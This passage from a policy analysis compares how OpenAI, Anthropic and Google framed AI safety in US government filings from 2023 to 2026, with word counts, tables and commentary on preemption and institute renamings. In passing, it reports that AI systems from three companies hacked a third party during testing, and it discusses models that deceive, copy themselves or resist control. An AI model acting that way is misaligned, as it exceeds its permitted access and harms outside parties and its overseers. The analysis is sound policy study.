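In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order couldn't cancel any of those laws itself. WLF (2026), the blog of the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation, concluded that preemption would still need a bipartisan compromise. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in November that EPIC had fought every federal attempt at preemption since the order, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws.

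The White House went back to Congress in March 2026 with a four-page framework that Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* described as "thin on details". According to Common Dreams, the framework would ban states from penalizing developers when other people misuse their models, which is close to what Google had requested a year earlier. Members of Congress have since offered more in return for preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a bipartisan House draft in June that would override state laws for three years. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that combines preemption with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models.

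Meanwhile, OpenAI changed its position again. Its June policy paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), supported mandatory federal testing of the most capable models before release, along with yearly outside audits. The company still wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks, but only with a comprehensive federal framework in place.

| | June 2023 | March 2025 | June 2026 |
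|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes, for future highly capable models | No | Yes, once the federal testing office is ready |
| Can the government stop a model? | Yes, by refusing a license | No | No, it can only recommend changes |
| Liability | No protection requested | Protection for companies that take part | No blanket protection |
| State laws | No request to override them | Override rules on frontier model security | Override them once federal rules exist |

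OpenAI also found a way to get uniform rules without Congress, which it calls "reverse federalism". Under this approach, states pass similar laws until they add up to a national standard. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised California, New York and Illinois for agreeing on published safety plans, incident reports and independent audits. But he still warned against a "patchwork of state laws" and didn't want states to run their own highly technical reviews. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* described the campaign as an attempt by AI companies to "work the refs" while there were no federal rules. That is surely partly right, since a company that helps to write the first few laws can shape the laws modeled on them. But the audits and incident reports are compulsory, which is more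 than OpenAI was offering in March 2025.

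## What did Anthropic keep, and what did it drop?

In March 2025 Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to test powerful AI models, as it had in June 2023. But it dropped or softened almost every request that would have imposed requirements on developers. It no longer asked for registration of training runs, mandatory outside red teaming or a halt on dangerous releases. Instead it asked for tighter export controls, better protection against theft, more electricity, more government use of AI and better economic data.

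Over the same period, Anthropic's evidence that AI models could be dangerous grew stronger. In 2023 the company was mostly proposing tests for weapons-related abilities, and by 2025 it had worrying results to report.

### The requests side by side

In the table below, "kept" means Anthropic made the request again in 2025 with about the same force. "Weakened" means Anthropic added a condition or made a duty voluntary, and "dropped" means nothing equivalent remains. "Partly new" marks two subjects that Anthropic raised briefly in 2023 and gave much more space in 2025.

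| Request | June 2023 | March 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government capacity to test models | Fund evaluations, with NIST as a likely home | Preserve the AI Safety Institute; NIST develops national security tests | Kept |
| Mandatory testing | All models, once research has set a risk threshold | Only if there is evidence of critical national security risks | Weakened |
| Disclosure of test methods and results | Required "in the near-term" | Encouraged | Weakened |
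| Outside red teaming before release | Mandatory | No requirement | Dropped |
| Registration of large training runs | From 10^26 FLOP | None | Dropped |
| Halting deployment | If a model exceeds the threshold without adequate safeguards | None | Dropped |
| Tests for deception and autonomy | Government funding | None | Dropped |
| Interpretability research | Government grants | None | Dropped |
| Whistleblower protection and incident reports | Both | Neither | Dropped |
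| Antitrust guidance on safety cooperation | Yes | None | Dropped |
| Public computing for researchers | More funding | None | Dropped |
| Security at AI companies | Mandatory software standards, two-person controls | New standards, intelligence sharing, incentives | Partly new |
| Chips and model weights | Tracking, as an option to explore | Tighter export controls | Partly new |
| Electricity | None | 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027 | New |
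| Government use of AI | None | Across all federal agencies | New |
| Economic monitoring | None | New survey questions and tax studies | New |

In June 2023, before the AI Safety Institute existed, Anthropic suggested NIST as "a natural home" for evaluation research. The Biden administration later put the institute there. By March 2025 the institute's future was in doubt. Michael Kratsios, Trump's nominee to run OSTP, had promised only to "assess" it, Transformer reported. Anthropic therefore took a small political risk when it asked the administration to preserve a Biden-era body with "safety" in its name.

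Anthropic asked for more on security in 2025 than in 2023, but relied less on requirements. In 2023 it wanted the government to require strict software standards for frontier systems. In 2025 it wanted NIST to write new standards, and "meaningful incentives" for companies to adopt them through the terms of federal contracts, so a company that didn't sell to the government could have ignored them.

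Anthropic dropped some requests that would have cost it nothing. In 2023 it asked for government grants for interpretability research. It compared the field's role to biology's role in medicine, and said the research might eventually catch safety problems, including deception, before release. Perhaps Anthropic thought that an administration that was firing recent hires would not want to fund new research. But it still asked for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, so it wasn't avoiding all requests for public spending.

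### Testing only after evidence of danger

In 2025 Anthropic still asked for mandatory testing, writing that if there is evidence of critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems for these risks". Neither OpenAI nor Google asked for mandatory testing in March 2025.

The 2023 version also had a condition, but it concerned the quality of the tests. Researchers first had to work out the risk threshold that models would be tested against. Once good tests existed, every model would have to take them, whether or not anyone suspected it was dangerous. Under the 2025 version, the government can require tests only after someone finds evidence of danger, which the tests themselves would normally provide.

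Anthropic saw this problem and proposed that the government gather the evidence itself:

1. The AI Safety Institute builds on the voluntary agreements it has already signed with AI companies, including Anthropic.
2. NIST works with the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security to develop tests for national security risks, in partnership with developers, and a procedure for running them.
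3. The government gets classified computing facilities to run the tests on, and hires people who understand both national security and AI.
4. If the results show critical risks, testing becomes mandatory.

The first three steps are sensible, and the government would need them under any testing law. But they depend on companies cooperating. Officials can test a model that is already on sale, but they generally need the developer's consent to examine one before release, and a developer with an alarming model has the most reason to refuse. Anthropic also didn't say how much evidence would be enough, or who would decide.

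Anthropic's later experience suggests that clear evidence may come slowly. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes a "zone of ambiguity" in the company's biological testing. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If lawmakers waited for proof before requiring tests, the requirement could easily come too late for several generations of models.

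Anthropic's request on disclosure changed in a similar way. The 2023 version would have required companies to report their evaluation methods and results, though they could keep sensitive details from the public. At the end of the 2025 filing, Anthropic asked the administration to find ways to "encourage AI companies to share more information" about development, testing and security. It hoped that companies would adopt a common disclosure standard, but it proposed no penalty for companies that did not disclose.

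Anthropic's public summary of the filing left out the conditional testing requirement, the filing's most demanding proposal for AI companies. But it connected the recommendations to Anthropic's "advocacy for responsible scaling policies", which the filing never mentioned. These policies are a developer's own rules for adding safeguards as its models become more capable.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1

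Anthropic supported its request for government testing with evidence from two models, one its own and one Chinese.

Anthropic told OSTP that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released in February 2025, "demonstrates concerning improvements in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development". Anthropic said it had found this in internal tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the American and British AI safety institutes. It expected AI capabilities to advance dramatically over the next two to four years, especially in biological weapons and cybersecurity.

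That is a striking thing for a company to tell the government about a product it sells, but it is vague. Anthropic gave no scores and didn't say which parts of weapons development the model could help with, or how much it helped compared with a textbook or a search engine. It referred readers to the model's system card for details. For the exercises with the two institutes, its footnote cites the June 2024 announcement of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An official who read only the filing could not have judged whether Anthropic's concern was justified.

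The second model was DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic's early tests found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was clearly malicious. Anthropic didn't say how many questions it had asked, or how American models did on the same ones.

The Claude result is about how much a model can help someone who wants a weapon, while the R1 result is about whether a model will answer harmful requests. Anthropic said that R1 did not have abilities that directly threatened national security, and a model that answers such requests is not very dangerous if its answers are useless. The worry is a later model that answers them usefully, particularly one that anyone can download. This is a good reason for the government to be able to test foreign models quickly. It also suggests a limit to mandatory testing, since no American law could have made DeepSeek test R1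 before putting it online.

Anthropic still discussed catastrophic risk in 2025, and it was more explicit about biological weapons than in 2023, when it mentioned only "weapons" in general. But although it now had test results that worried it, it asked for less than the mandatory safety regime it had sought when the danger was mostly hypothetical.

### One line about control

Anthropic kept much more of its material on misuse than on loss of control. In 2023 it wanted tests for deception and for whether a model could copy itself and earn money. In 2025 it raised this concern only in the last of eight bullet points on security at AI companies. There it asked the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence to study security requirements that might become appropriate "to ensure sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models". An agentic model pursues a task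 through many steps without constant human direction.

Even this line is ambiguous. It ends a list about spies and thieves, so "control" could mean preventing anyone from stealing or hijacking the model. But the word "agentic" suggests a broader meaning, because a model's independence would matter less if theft were the only danger. Most likely, someone at Anthropic wanted the government to start thinking about models that resist control, and chose wording that wouldn't draw attention.

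The omission is odd given what Anthropic was predicting. It told OSTP that "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work independently for days or weeks, and operate laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. Anthropic compared it to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It discussed what would happen if an adversary obtained such a system and how the system would affect the economy, but not what would happen if the system had aims of its own.

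### The new requests

By 2025 Anthropic introduced itself as a "frontier AI model developer" and no longer as a safety company. In 2023 it had explained that, as a public benefit corporation, it could legally put its mission ahead of maximizing shareholder returns. In 2025 it instead mentioned that it was one of the country's ten most valuable private companies. Its attitude to competition also changed. In 2023 it warned that careless disclosure rules might speed up "race dynamics" between developers or hostile states. In 2025 it wanted America to remain "dominant over China and our other adversaries".

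Several of the new requests fit the newer description, most clearly those on government use of AI. Anthropic wanted the administration to find every case where federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to that work. Taken literally, this covers almost every office job in the government. Anthropic suggested starting with large programs such as tax processing, veterans' health care and Social Security, and it wanted the president's budget to include money for substantial AI purchases. It already had government agencies as customers. The plan might well have saved taxpayers money, but it would also have created an enormous market for Claude.

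The security requests are closer to Anthropic's earlier concerns. It asked for these measures, among others:

- classified and unclassified channels through which AI companies and intelligence agencies could warn each other about threats
- faster security clearances for people in the industry
- standards for keeping model weights encrypted even while a model is running
- a higher priority for intelligence on AI development by adversaries

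These measures would help protect Anthropic's property at public expense, but they also matter for safety, because a thief who takes a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Theft would undermine export controls too, since a stolen model gives a foreign developer the results of computing power that the controls were meant to deny it. Anthropic's proposed anti-smuggling agreements would have required countries to adopt American-style export controls, act against smugglers and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

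Anthropic's requests on economic monitoring have little obvious commercial value. It asked the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to its surveys of businesses and of how Americans spend their time. It also wanted the White House to study how AI might change the tax base, since governments collect much of their revenue from wages. These proposals are cheap, and failing to act on them would be hard to make up for later, because nobody can go back and collect data from before a change in the job market. But they are a small response to a technology that Anthropic expected to "fundamentally transform our economy".

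### Timid or realistic?

The most detailed criticism came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI. In *AI #107*, he called the filing a "least you can do" agenda, made up almost entirely of "free actions" that imposed no costs or requirements on private companies, with export controls the one exception. He noticed that the testing proposals didn't even include asking developers to tell the government when they were training a frontier model. Anthropic had proposed that in 2023. Mowshowitz's main objection was that Anthropic predicted AI would transform the world within a few years but asked for nothing on that scale. A week later, in *OpenAI #11*, he said he especially disliked how aggressively Anthropic had sidelined existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

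Mowshowitz overstates his case slightly. The conditional testing rule is still a requirement, even if it might never take effect, and security terms in federal contracts would bind the companies that signed them. But he is right about the general pattern. He also supported nearly all of the recommendations; the only exception was the details of the chip controls, on which he took no position. In *More on Various AI Action Plans*, written after he had read the filings from OpenAI and Google, he called Anthropic's "relatively strong". He thought the company was trying to do better than ordinary corporate lobbying while "strategically biting their tongue".

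Other commentators were kinder from the start, or at least expected less. Transformer judged Google's filing weaker than Anthropic's, and OpenAI's weaker still. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #50* advised against treating any of the three filings as a complete or even accurate account of a company's views, because they were "political documents" written for a particular audience. The speaker in *The White House AI Action Plan*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said that Anthropic had "some really great stuff" on monitoring the labor market. His own list of what a serious plan might include also had mandatory testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which Anthropic supported only if evidence showed it was needed.

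The two sides disagree about whether asking for more would have achieved anything, but hardly anyone on either side thought Anthropic's requests were bad. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan gives some support to the view that Anthropic was being realistic. It endorsed frontier model testing by CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, which the administration could have closed. The plan also backed faster permits and wider federal use of AI, but nearly every company asked for those, so Anthropic can't take much credit for them.

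The plan also shows that Anthropic was too cautious in at least one area. The administration gave priority to research on interpretability, controlling AI systems and making them robust against attack. Anthropic hadn't asked for any of this in March, although it had requested interpretability grants two years earlier. It evidently could have repeated that request without offending anyone. The administration might still have rejected a registry or mandatory red teaming, which would have placed duties on companies.

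Asking for too little also hurts credibility. Hashim, in *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, later made this point about Anthropic's chief executive, whose policy proposals he called "timid". He argued that if the proposals fall short of the warnings, people can easily dismiss the warnings as hype. The March filing had the same problem. An official who read that a country of geniuses might arrive by 2027, and then that the Census Bureau should revise some survey questions, could reasonably have wondered whether Anthropic believed its own forecast.

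### What came back

Anthropic began asking for binding rules again within months. When the White House released the Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic responded by praising most of it but asking for more on transparency. It argued that leading developers should have to meet "basic and publicly-verifiable standards" for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, including public reports on their safety testing. Since the plan was already final, criticizing it could no longer keep Anthropic's proposals out of it.

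The response differs considerably from the March filing. Anthropic wrote openly about "catastrophic risks" and used the word "safety" four times in about 1,250 words, never in an institution's name. It called the plan's attention to misuse and future risks "appropriate and excellent", and singled out the research on interpretability and control. It criticized the administration for reversing its policy on sales of the H20 chip to China, and opposed blocking states from passing AI laws if the federal government failed to act.

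The July request went further on disclosure than the one from 2023, which would have let companies keep sensitive test results confidential. It was otherwise modest. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, which set out the proposal, called for "flexible, lightweight requirements" and noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar policies. The proposal would mainly have made existing practice compulsory, so that a company couldn't quietly abandon it. Anthropic's response to the plan did not bring back the registry, mandatory red teaming or the power to halt a release.

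No Anthropic filing is publicly known from the autumn consultation, in which OSTP (2025) asked for regulatory changes that would "promote AI innovation and adoption". The company may have sent one without publicizing it. By then it had endorsed SB 53, a California transparency law for frontier developers that took effect in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the law covers safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Anthropic was therefore supporting incident reporting and whistleblower protections at state level, after requesting them from the federal government in 2023 and leaving them out of its March 2025 submission.

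Anthropic revived its larger requests in June 2026. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed requiring developers of the most capable models to test them for a defined set of catastrophic risks, even without prior evidence of danger. The company also wanted independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous releases, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. That power comes close to the halt on deployment Anthropic had proposed in 2023.

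Anthropic explained that AI was moving faster than government. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company said that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient", less than a year after making transparency its main request. In an accompanying essay, Amodei worried that early government actions were at least a year behind the technology. Anthropic also went back to naming loss of control directly. Its policy page now lists "the loss of control of AI systems" among the most serious risks, next to biological weapons and cyberattacks.

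## Was safety renamed as national security?

Safety was partly renamed as national security. Counting security terms such as "CBRN" and "cyber" as safety language shrinks the decline by about a third in OpenAI's filings and by up to 57% in Anthropic's. But the companies mostly renamed one kind of danger, a hostile person misusing a model, and when they did, they rarely repeated the developer duties they had once accepted.

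Some people argue that the companies had the same fears in 2025 as in 2023 and wanted the same government action, but chose words the new administration would accept. Platformer described Anthropic that way, comparing the company to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter. The idea is plausible, because a biological weapon is just as deadly whether officials call it a safety risk or a security risk. It is also hard to disprove without a clear test, since almost any request to the US government can mention national security.

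### A test for renaming

Take a passage from 2025, find the closest passage in the same company's 2023 filing, and compare:

1. the hazard, meaning what could go wrong
2. the remedy, meaning what the company wants done about it
3. the party bound, meaning who would have to act
4. the reason for acting

A company has reframed a 2023 passage if the 2025 version gives a different reason but keeps the same hazard, the same remedy and the same party bound by it. If any of those three has changed, the substance has changed. A 2025 passage with no counterpart in 2023 is new. This test is strict, because it counts a request repeated in a weaker form as a change in substance, and it can't show what a company privately believes.

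OpenAI's 2025 request for common testing standards counts as a safety proposal renamed as national security. In 2023 OpenAI hoped to help develop best practices for "assessing emerging risks in highly capable foundation models". In 2025 it wanted the government to coordinate standards for "evaluating and safeguarding frontier models from national security risks". Both passages propose shared testing methods, and neither would require anyone to use them. It is less clear whether they address the same risks, because OpenAI defined neither "emerging risks" nor "national security risks". Its 2023 discussion of dangerous capabilities also covered misaligned models. If OpenAI meant "emerging risks" to include those, the 2025 request renames only the part of the 2023 proposal that concerns misuse.

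In the next item on its 2025 list, OpenAI asked the government for "tools and classified threat intelligence" to reduce national security risks that frontier models make worse, such as cyber and CBRN risks. The closest match from 2023 is the company's licensing proposal for models that might endanger public safety. The hazard is much the same, and the 2025 wording describes it more specifically. But the remedy changed from a license to a supply of intelligence, and the burden moved from the developer to the government. OpenAI therefore replaced its 2023 policy on dangerous models rather than renaming it, though a reader who searched only for weapons terms would conclude that the company had kept it.

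Anthropic's sentence requiring testing only after evidence of critical national security risks also fails. It still binds the developer, as in 2023, but the condition weakens the remedy, and the hazard no longer clearly includes models that deceive people or copy themselves. Anthropic's request for NIST to develop tests passes for weapons and cyberattacks.

In 2025 Google asked the administration to identify capabilities that could raise national security risks, and to work with industry on "standardized industry protocols, secure data-sharing, standards, and safeguards". Press accounts of its 2023 comment mention nothing similar, so this request looks new rather than renamed. Google also proposed "home government" testing, or "test once, run everywhere", in which a developer would work with its own government on tests and other countries would accept the results. This would give governments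 a real part in testing and spare Google repeated tests abroad. Google also wanted governments to agree on "risk thresholds", a term Anthropic used in its 2023 filing, but it didn't say what should happen to a model that crossed one.

### Counting again with security words

A wider word list tests the renaming explanation more fairly. It adds "CBRN", "biological", "national security risk" and every word containing "cyber" to "safety", and otherwise follows the earlier count's rules. The last column keeps the original uses of "safety" but excludes uses of the added terms that aren't about dangers from AI models.

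| Filing | "Safety" only | Wider list | Wider list, added terms about AI dangers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 9 (4.0 per 1,000 words) | 9 (4.0) | 9 (4.0) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 3 (0.5) | 9 (1.6) | 7 (1.3) |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 35 (5.0) | 35 or more | 35 or more |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 3 (0.9) | 11 (3.2) | 9 (2.6) |
| Google, 2025 | 1 (0.3) | 11 (3.1) | 5 (1.4) |

OpenAI used none of the added terms in 2023 and used them six times in 2025. Counting them together with "safety" gives nine uses in each year, but the 2025 filing is more than twice as long. The density of these terms therefore falls by 59% on the wider list, compared with 86% for "safety" alone, so widening the list removes a little under a third of the measured fall.

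Two of OpenAI's six added uses have nothing to do with dangerous models. One is about cybersecurity rules for cloud software the government buys, and the other is about protecting data centers abroad. Without those two uses, the fall is 68%, only about a fifth smaller than the original fall. Three of the remaining four uses are in a single sentence, which asks for classified intelligence.

Renaming explains more of the fall at Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic used "biological" three times, always about weapons, and "national security risks" twice, both times about what AI systems might do. Its density falls by 35% on the wider list, compared with 82% for "safety" alone. This estimate favors the renaming explanation as much as possible, because it adds nothing to the 2023 total of 35, even though Anthropic also wrote about cyberattacks that year. Renaming therefore explains at most 57% of the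 fall, or 43% if the added terms have to be about dangers from AI.

The wider list is also biased toward finding that safety was renamed, since all the words it adds were popular in 2025. OpenAI used "dangerous" five times in 2023, each time about what models can do, and never in 2025. Adding it to the wider list would raise OpenAI's 2023 count to 14, or 6.2 per 1,000 words, and the fall from 2023 to 2025 would be 74%.

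Renaming could explain more of the decline in word counts than in any other measure. It can't account for any of the fall in the share of text about safety, because that measure included relevant passages whatever words they used.

### What the companies meant by national security

The list includes "national security risk" but not "national security" by itself. Adding the shorter phrase would raise OpenAI's 2025 total to 28 uses, or 5.1 per 1,000 words, which is more than in 2023. Sorting the uses by meaning shows that it would be wrong to read this increase as growth in OpenAI's safety content.

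| 2025 filing | Uses of "national security" | What models could do, or testing for it | Government purchases and use of AI | Rivalry, general aims and other policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 23 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| Google | 15 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

OpenAI used the phrase "national security" four times as often about working for the government as about dangers from AI. It wanted money for "bespoke national security pilot projects", custom models trained on classified data, and quicker security clearances for AI companies. Most of the remaining uses, including three about copyright, support something else that OpenAI wanted, often with reference to China.

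Google once called old technology in government computer systems a "national security risk" and said it cost taxpayers more. It was arguing that the government should buy from a wider range of cloud suppliers, of which Google is one. The risk may be real, but it is unrelated to frontier models.

Anthropic is the exception. More than half of its uses of "national security" are in the chapter about testing AI models, so the term usually referred to something that would also have counted as safety in 2023. Platformer's comparison with a pill hidden in peanut butter therefore fits Anthropic fairly well. It would fit OpenAI badly, because OpenAI's passages on national security contained little about safety.

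### What dropped out

Misuse is easy to restate as a security problem because it involves an enemy. The March 2025 filings contain almost nothing about the danger of a model acting against human intentions, which may involve no enemy.

In 2023, OpenAI warned about models that are not "properly aligned with human values". In 2025, it used "aligned" four times, but never about AI models matching human values. It wrote about a world aligned to democratic values, countries aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, "CCP-aligned AI infrastructure", and research labs aligned with local industries. Google mentioned progress toward artificial general intelligence, but concluded only that the government should protect American leadership and national security. Anthropic came closest to discussing misalignment, with one ambiguous line about control of "highly agentic models".

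Accidents also largely disappeared from OpenAI's account of AI risks. In 2023, its testers looked for "edge cases and other potential failure modes", which can do harm without anyone intending it. Nearly all the dangers it described in 2025 involved deliberate wrongdoing, such as DeepSeek obeying an order from Beijing to manipulate its models, or a foreign model containing a back door.

Later events made this gap look serious. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that one of their systems had hacked a third party during testing. A company's own model breaking into another company's computers is a security problem, but it isn't the work of a spy or a terrorist, and better intelligence about China wouldn't have prevented it.

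Weeks after the first of these breaches, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Such tests are useful, but they show only whether a model can break into a network. Whether it will do so without being told to needs a separate test. The framework may include one, but outsiders can't check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the framework.

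That secrecy also suggests a decline in what developers said they owed the public. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it was "reasonable for external stakeholders to expect information" about topics such as its usage policies and its monitoring for abuse. In 2025 it proposed to keep the government informed and asked for "strong protections" for anything companies shared. Google supported voluntary reports for users but opposed mandatory disclosures that might "compromise national security" by showing adversaries how to get around a model's safeguards.

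Google has a point, because nobody should publish a working method for extracting weapons advice from a model. Anthropic wanted a confidential registry in 2023 for similar reasons. But most safety information isn't that sensitive. A hospital choosing a model could learn whether the developer had tested it, and whether it had failed, without learning how to attack it. If companies report only to security agencies, the hospital has to trust that someone in the government has read the results and would act on them.

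### The institutes changed their names too

The British government made a similar change shortly before the companies filed. On February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

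Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". That was not quite true. eWeek pointed out that the institute's mission in 2023 was to "explore all the risks", and Kraus notes that it had pledged to study bias and misinformation. But on catastrophic risk, the British renaming was close to a change of name only, because the institute still studied the most serious hazards and still did so by testing models.

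Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025), a government minister, included loss of control in a letter about security. He told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that risks might come not only from malicious people but "from the models themselves", and that "we cannot afford to ignore them". He took the warning from the *International AI Safety Report*. Anthropic cited the same report to OSTP ten days later, but to support a sentence about biological weapons and cybersecurity. Kyle's letter shows that the new vocabulary didn't force anyone to leave out loss of control.

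Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name that mentions neither safety nor security. Opinions differed on how much else had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement MacKenzie published for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvão (2025), one of the Harvard researchers who classified the Action Plan responses, saw the emphasis moving "from safety to secure innovation".

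A government taskforce on testing AI for national security risks began before the AI Safety Institute was renamed CAISI, and NIST says the taskforce has grown under CAISI to include more than ten agencies. Officials therefore didn't invent the focus on security to please Trump.

The center's job did change, however. The government has since renamed it again, after adopting "super intelligence" as its preferred term for AI, a change that Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, describes. It is now CAISSI, and its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists these duties among others:

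- reaching voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for national security risks
- assessing American and foreign systems, including foreign ones that may contain back doors
- guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments

By the renaming test, the first duty is mostly a continuation, while the last is a new task. It is an odd task for a testing body because it gives officials a reason to play down problems that a foreign regulator might act on.

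The page also says the center's evaluations will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" may narrow the work more than "security" does. A tester can show that a model answers questions about pathogens, but it is much harder to show in advance that a future model will escape its developer's control. Researchers shouldn't have to demonstrate a danger before investigating whether it exists.

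### Was it good persuasion?

The best argument for the new vocabulary is that the old one had begun to put off some Republicans. Kraus reports that in April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused one nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with what he called Biden-era censorship. An official who shared that view might have dismissed a submission about "safety", but would have found it hard to object to a test for biological weapons. Another argument is that security agencies have classified knowledge and money that a standards office lacks.

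The administration kept the American testing body, which is consistent with that argument but doesn't prove it. OpenAI and Google also saw a use for federal testing, and dealing with one friendly office suited companies, so the institute might have survived whatever words Anthropic used.

The US center for AI safety has not flourished. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, put the center's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center had no permanent leader, it had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. NIST still posts draft guidance from the center, including practices for responding to incidents during training and testing, but the reports on how safely particular systems performed are missing. Congress asked about those reports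 in August, and they are the ones the public would most want to see.

The case against the security frame is that people look for the problems their job description names. After Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" under the banner of security could clear AI systems before they were ready. Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was particularly worried about military use. Frontier models have security weaknesses of their own, and an adversary could extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She wanted independent evaluators that had no partnerships with the companies.

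OpenAI's 2025 proposal illustrates her worry. The office that would coordinate standards for frontier models would also create "glide paths" for companies to win government contracts, including national security projects. Its staff would help sell the products they were supposed to judge. The office could still do honest testing, but it would be under pressure to find no problems with the models.

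A security framing can be broader than this. By January 2026 CAISI was asking how to secure AI agents, whose risks "may impact public safety", according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). The policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes much further and would regulate AI the way the United States regulates nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, with published hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and a company that hid known risks would face consequences.

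That proposal uses national security arguments at least as heavily as the companies did, and it includes nearly everything they left out. The companies could have used the same language in March 2025 to ask for binding rules. Fear of the word "safety" explains why they wrote "national security", but not why OpenAI stopped asking for licenses or Anthropic stopped asking for a halt on dangerous releases.

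## How much of the change came from the questions the government asked?

The government's questions explain a good deal of the change, probably more at Google than at OpenAI. In 2023 NTIA asked about little except audits and oversight, while in 2025 OSTP asked how to keep America ahead in AI. On a generous estimate, that change of subject could account for about 70% of the fall in the share of OpenAI's text that was about safety. It does not explain well why OpenAI stopped proposing licenses, because none of NTIA's questions had mentioned them.

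### What each notice asked for

NTIA asked how to give outsiders "reliable evidence" that AI systems are trustworthy. Of its 34 questions, 33 concern audits, assessments, certification or other forms of accountability, and the other is about encouraging good documentation. NTIA asked when audits should take place, what they cost and who should pay. It asked almost nothing about catastrophe. Question 4, on "systemic and/or collective risks of harm", comes closest, but its examples include workplace safety and the democratic process as well as "emergent risks".

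The February 2025 notice, which the National Science Foundation published for OSTP, contains no questions. OSTP asked for "the highest priority policy actions" and offered an open list of 19 topics. Three of them clearly invite safety content: "explainability and assurance of AI model outputs", "risks, regulation and governance", and "technical and safety standards". A company could write about evaluations and stay on topic. But the notice clearly did not invite proposals for licensing. OSTP said it wanted to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation", and complained that Biden's executive order had hampered innovation in this way.

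In September 2025, OSTP asked six questions about federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. It did not invite safety content in any of them. But OSTP also wrote that the country could not realize AI's benefits through "complete de-regulation". It was looking for rules based on outdated assumptions, such as approval procedures designed for medical devices that stay the same after they go on sale.

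The table also includes a broader consultation that OSTP ran in 2023. An item counts as inviting safety content if a direct answer would have to discuss evaluations, oversight of developers or catastrophic risk.

| Notice | What the agency wanted | Questions or topics | Inviting safety content |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, April 2023 | Ways to make AI accountable | 34 | 33 |
| OSTP, May 2023 | National priorities for AI | 29 | 4 |
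| OSTP, February 2025 | Priority actions for American AI dominance | 19 | 3 |
| OSTP, September 2025 | Federal rules that hinder AI | 6 | 0 |

Some of the safety text from 2023 reveals only that the companies were answering NTIA's questions about audits. One way to estimate how much is to divide OpenAI's 2023 safety text into what NTIA had asked about and what OpenAI added:

1. About 750 of the 1,150 words cover red teaming, existing tests, outside assessments and what the government should expect of developers. These answer NTIA's questions fairly directly and make up 33% of the filing.
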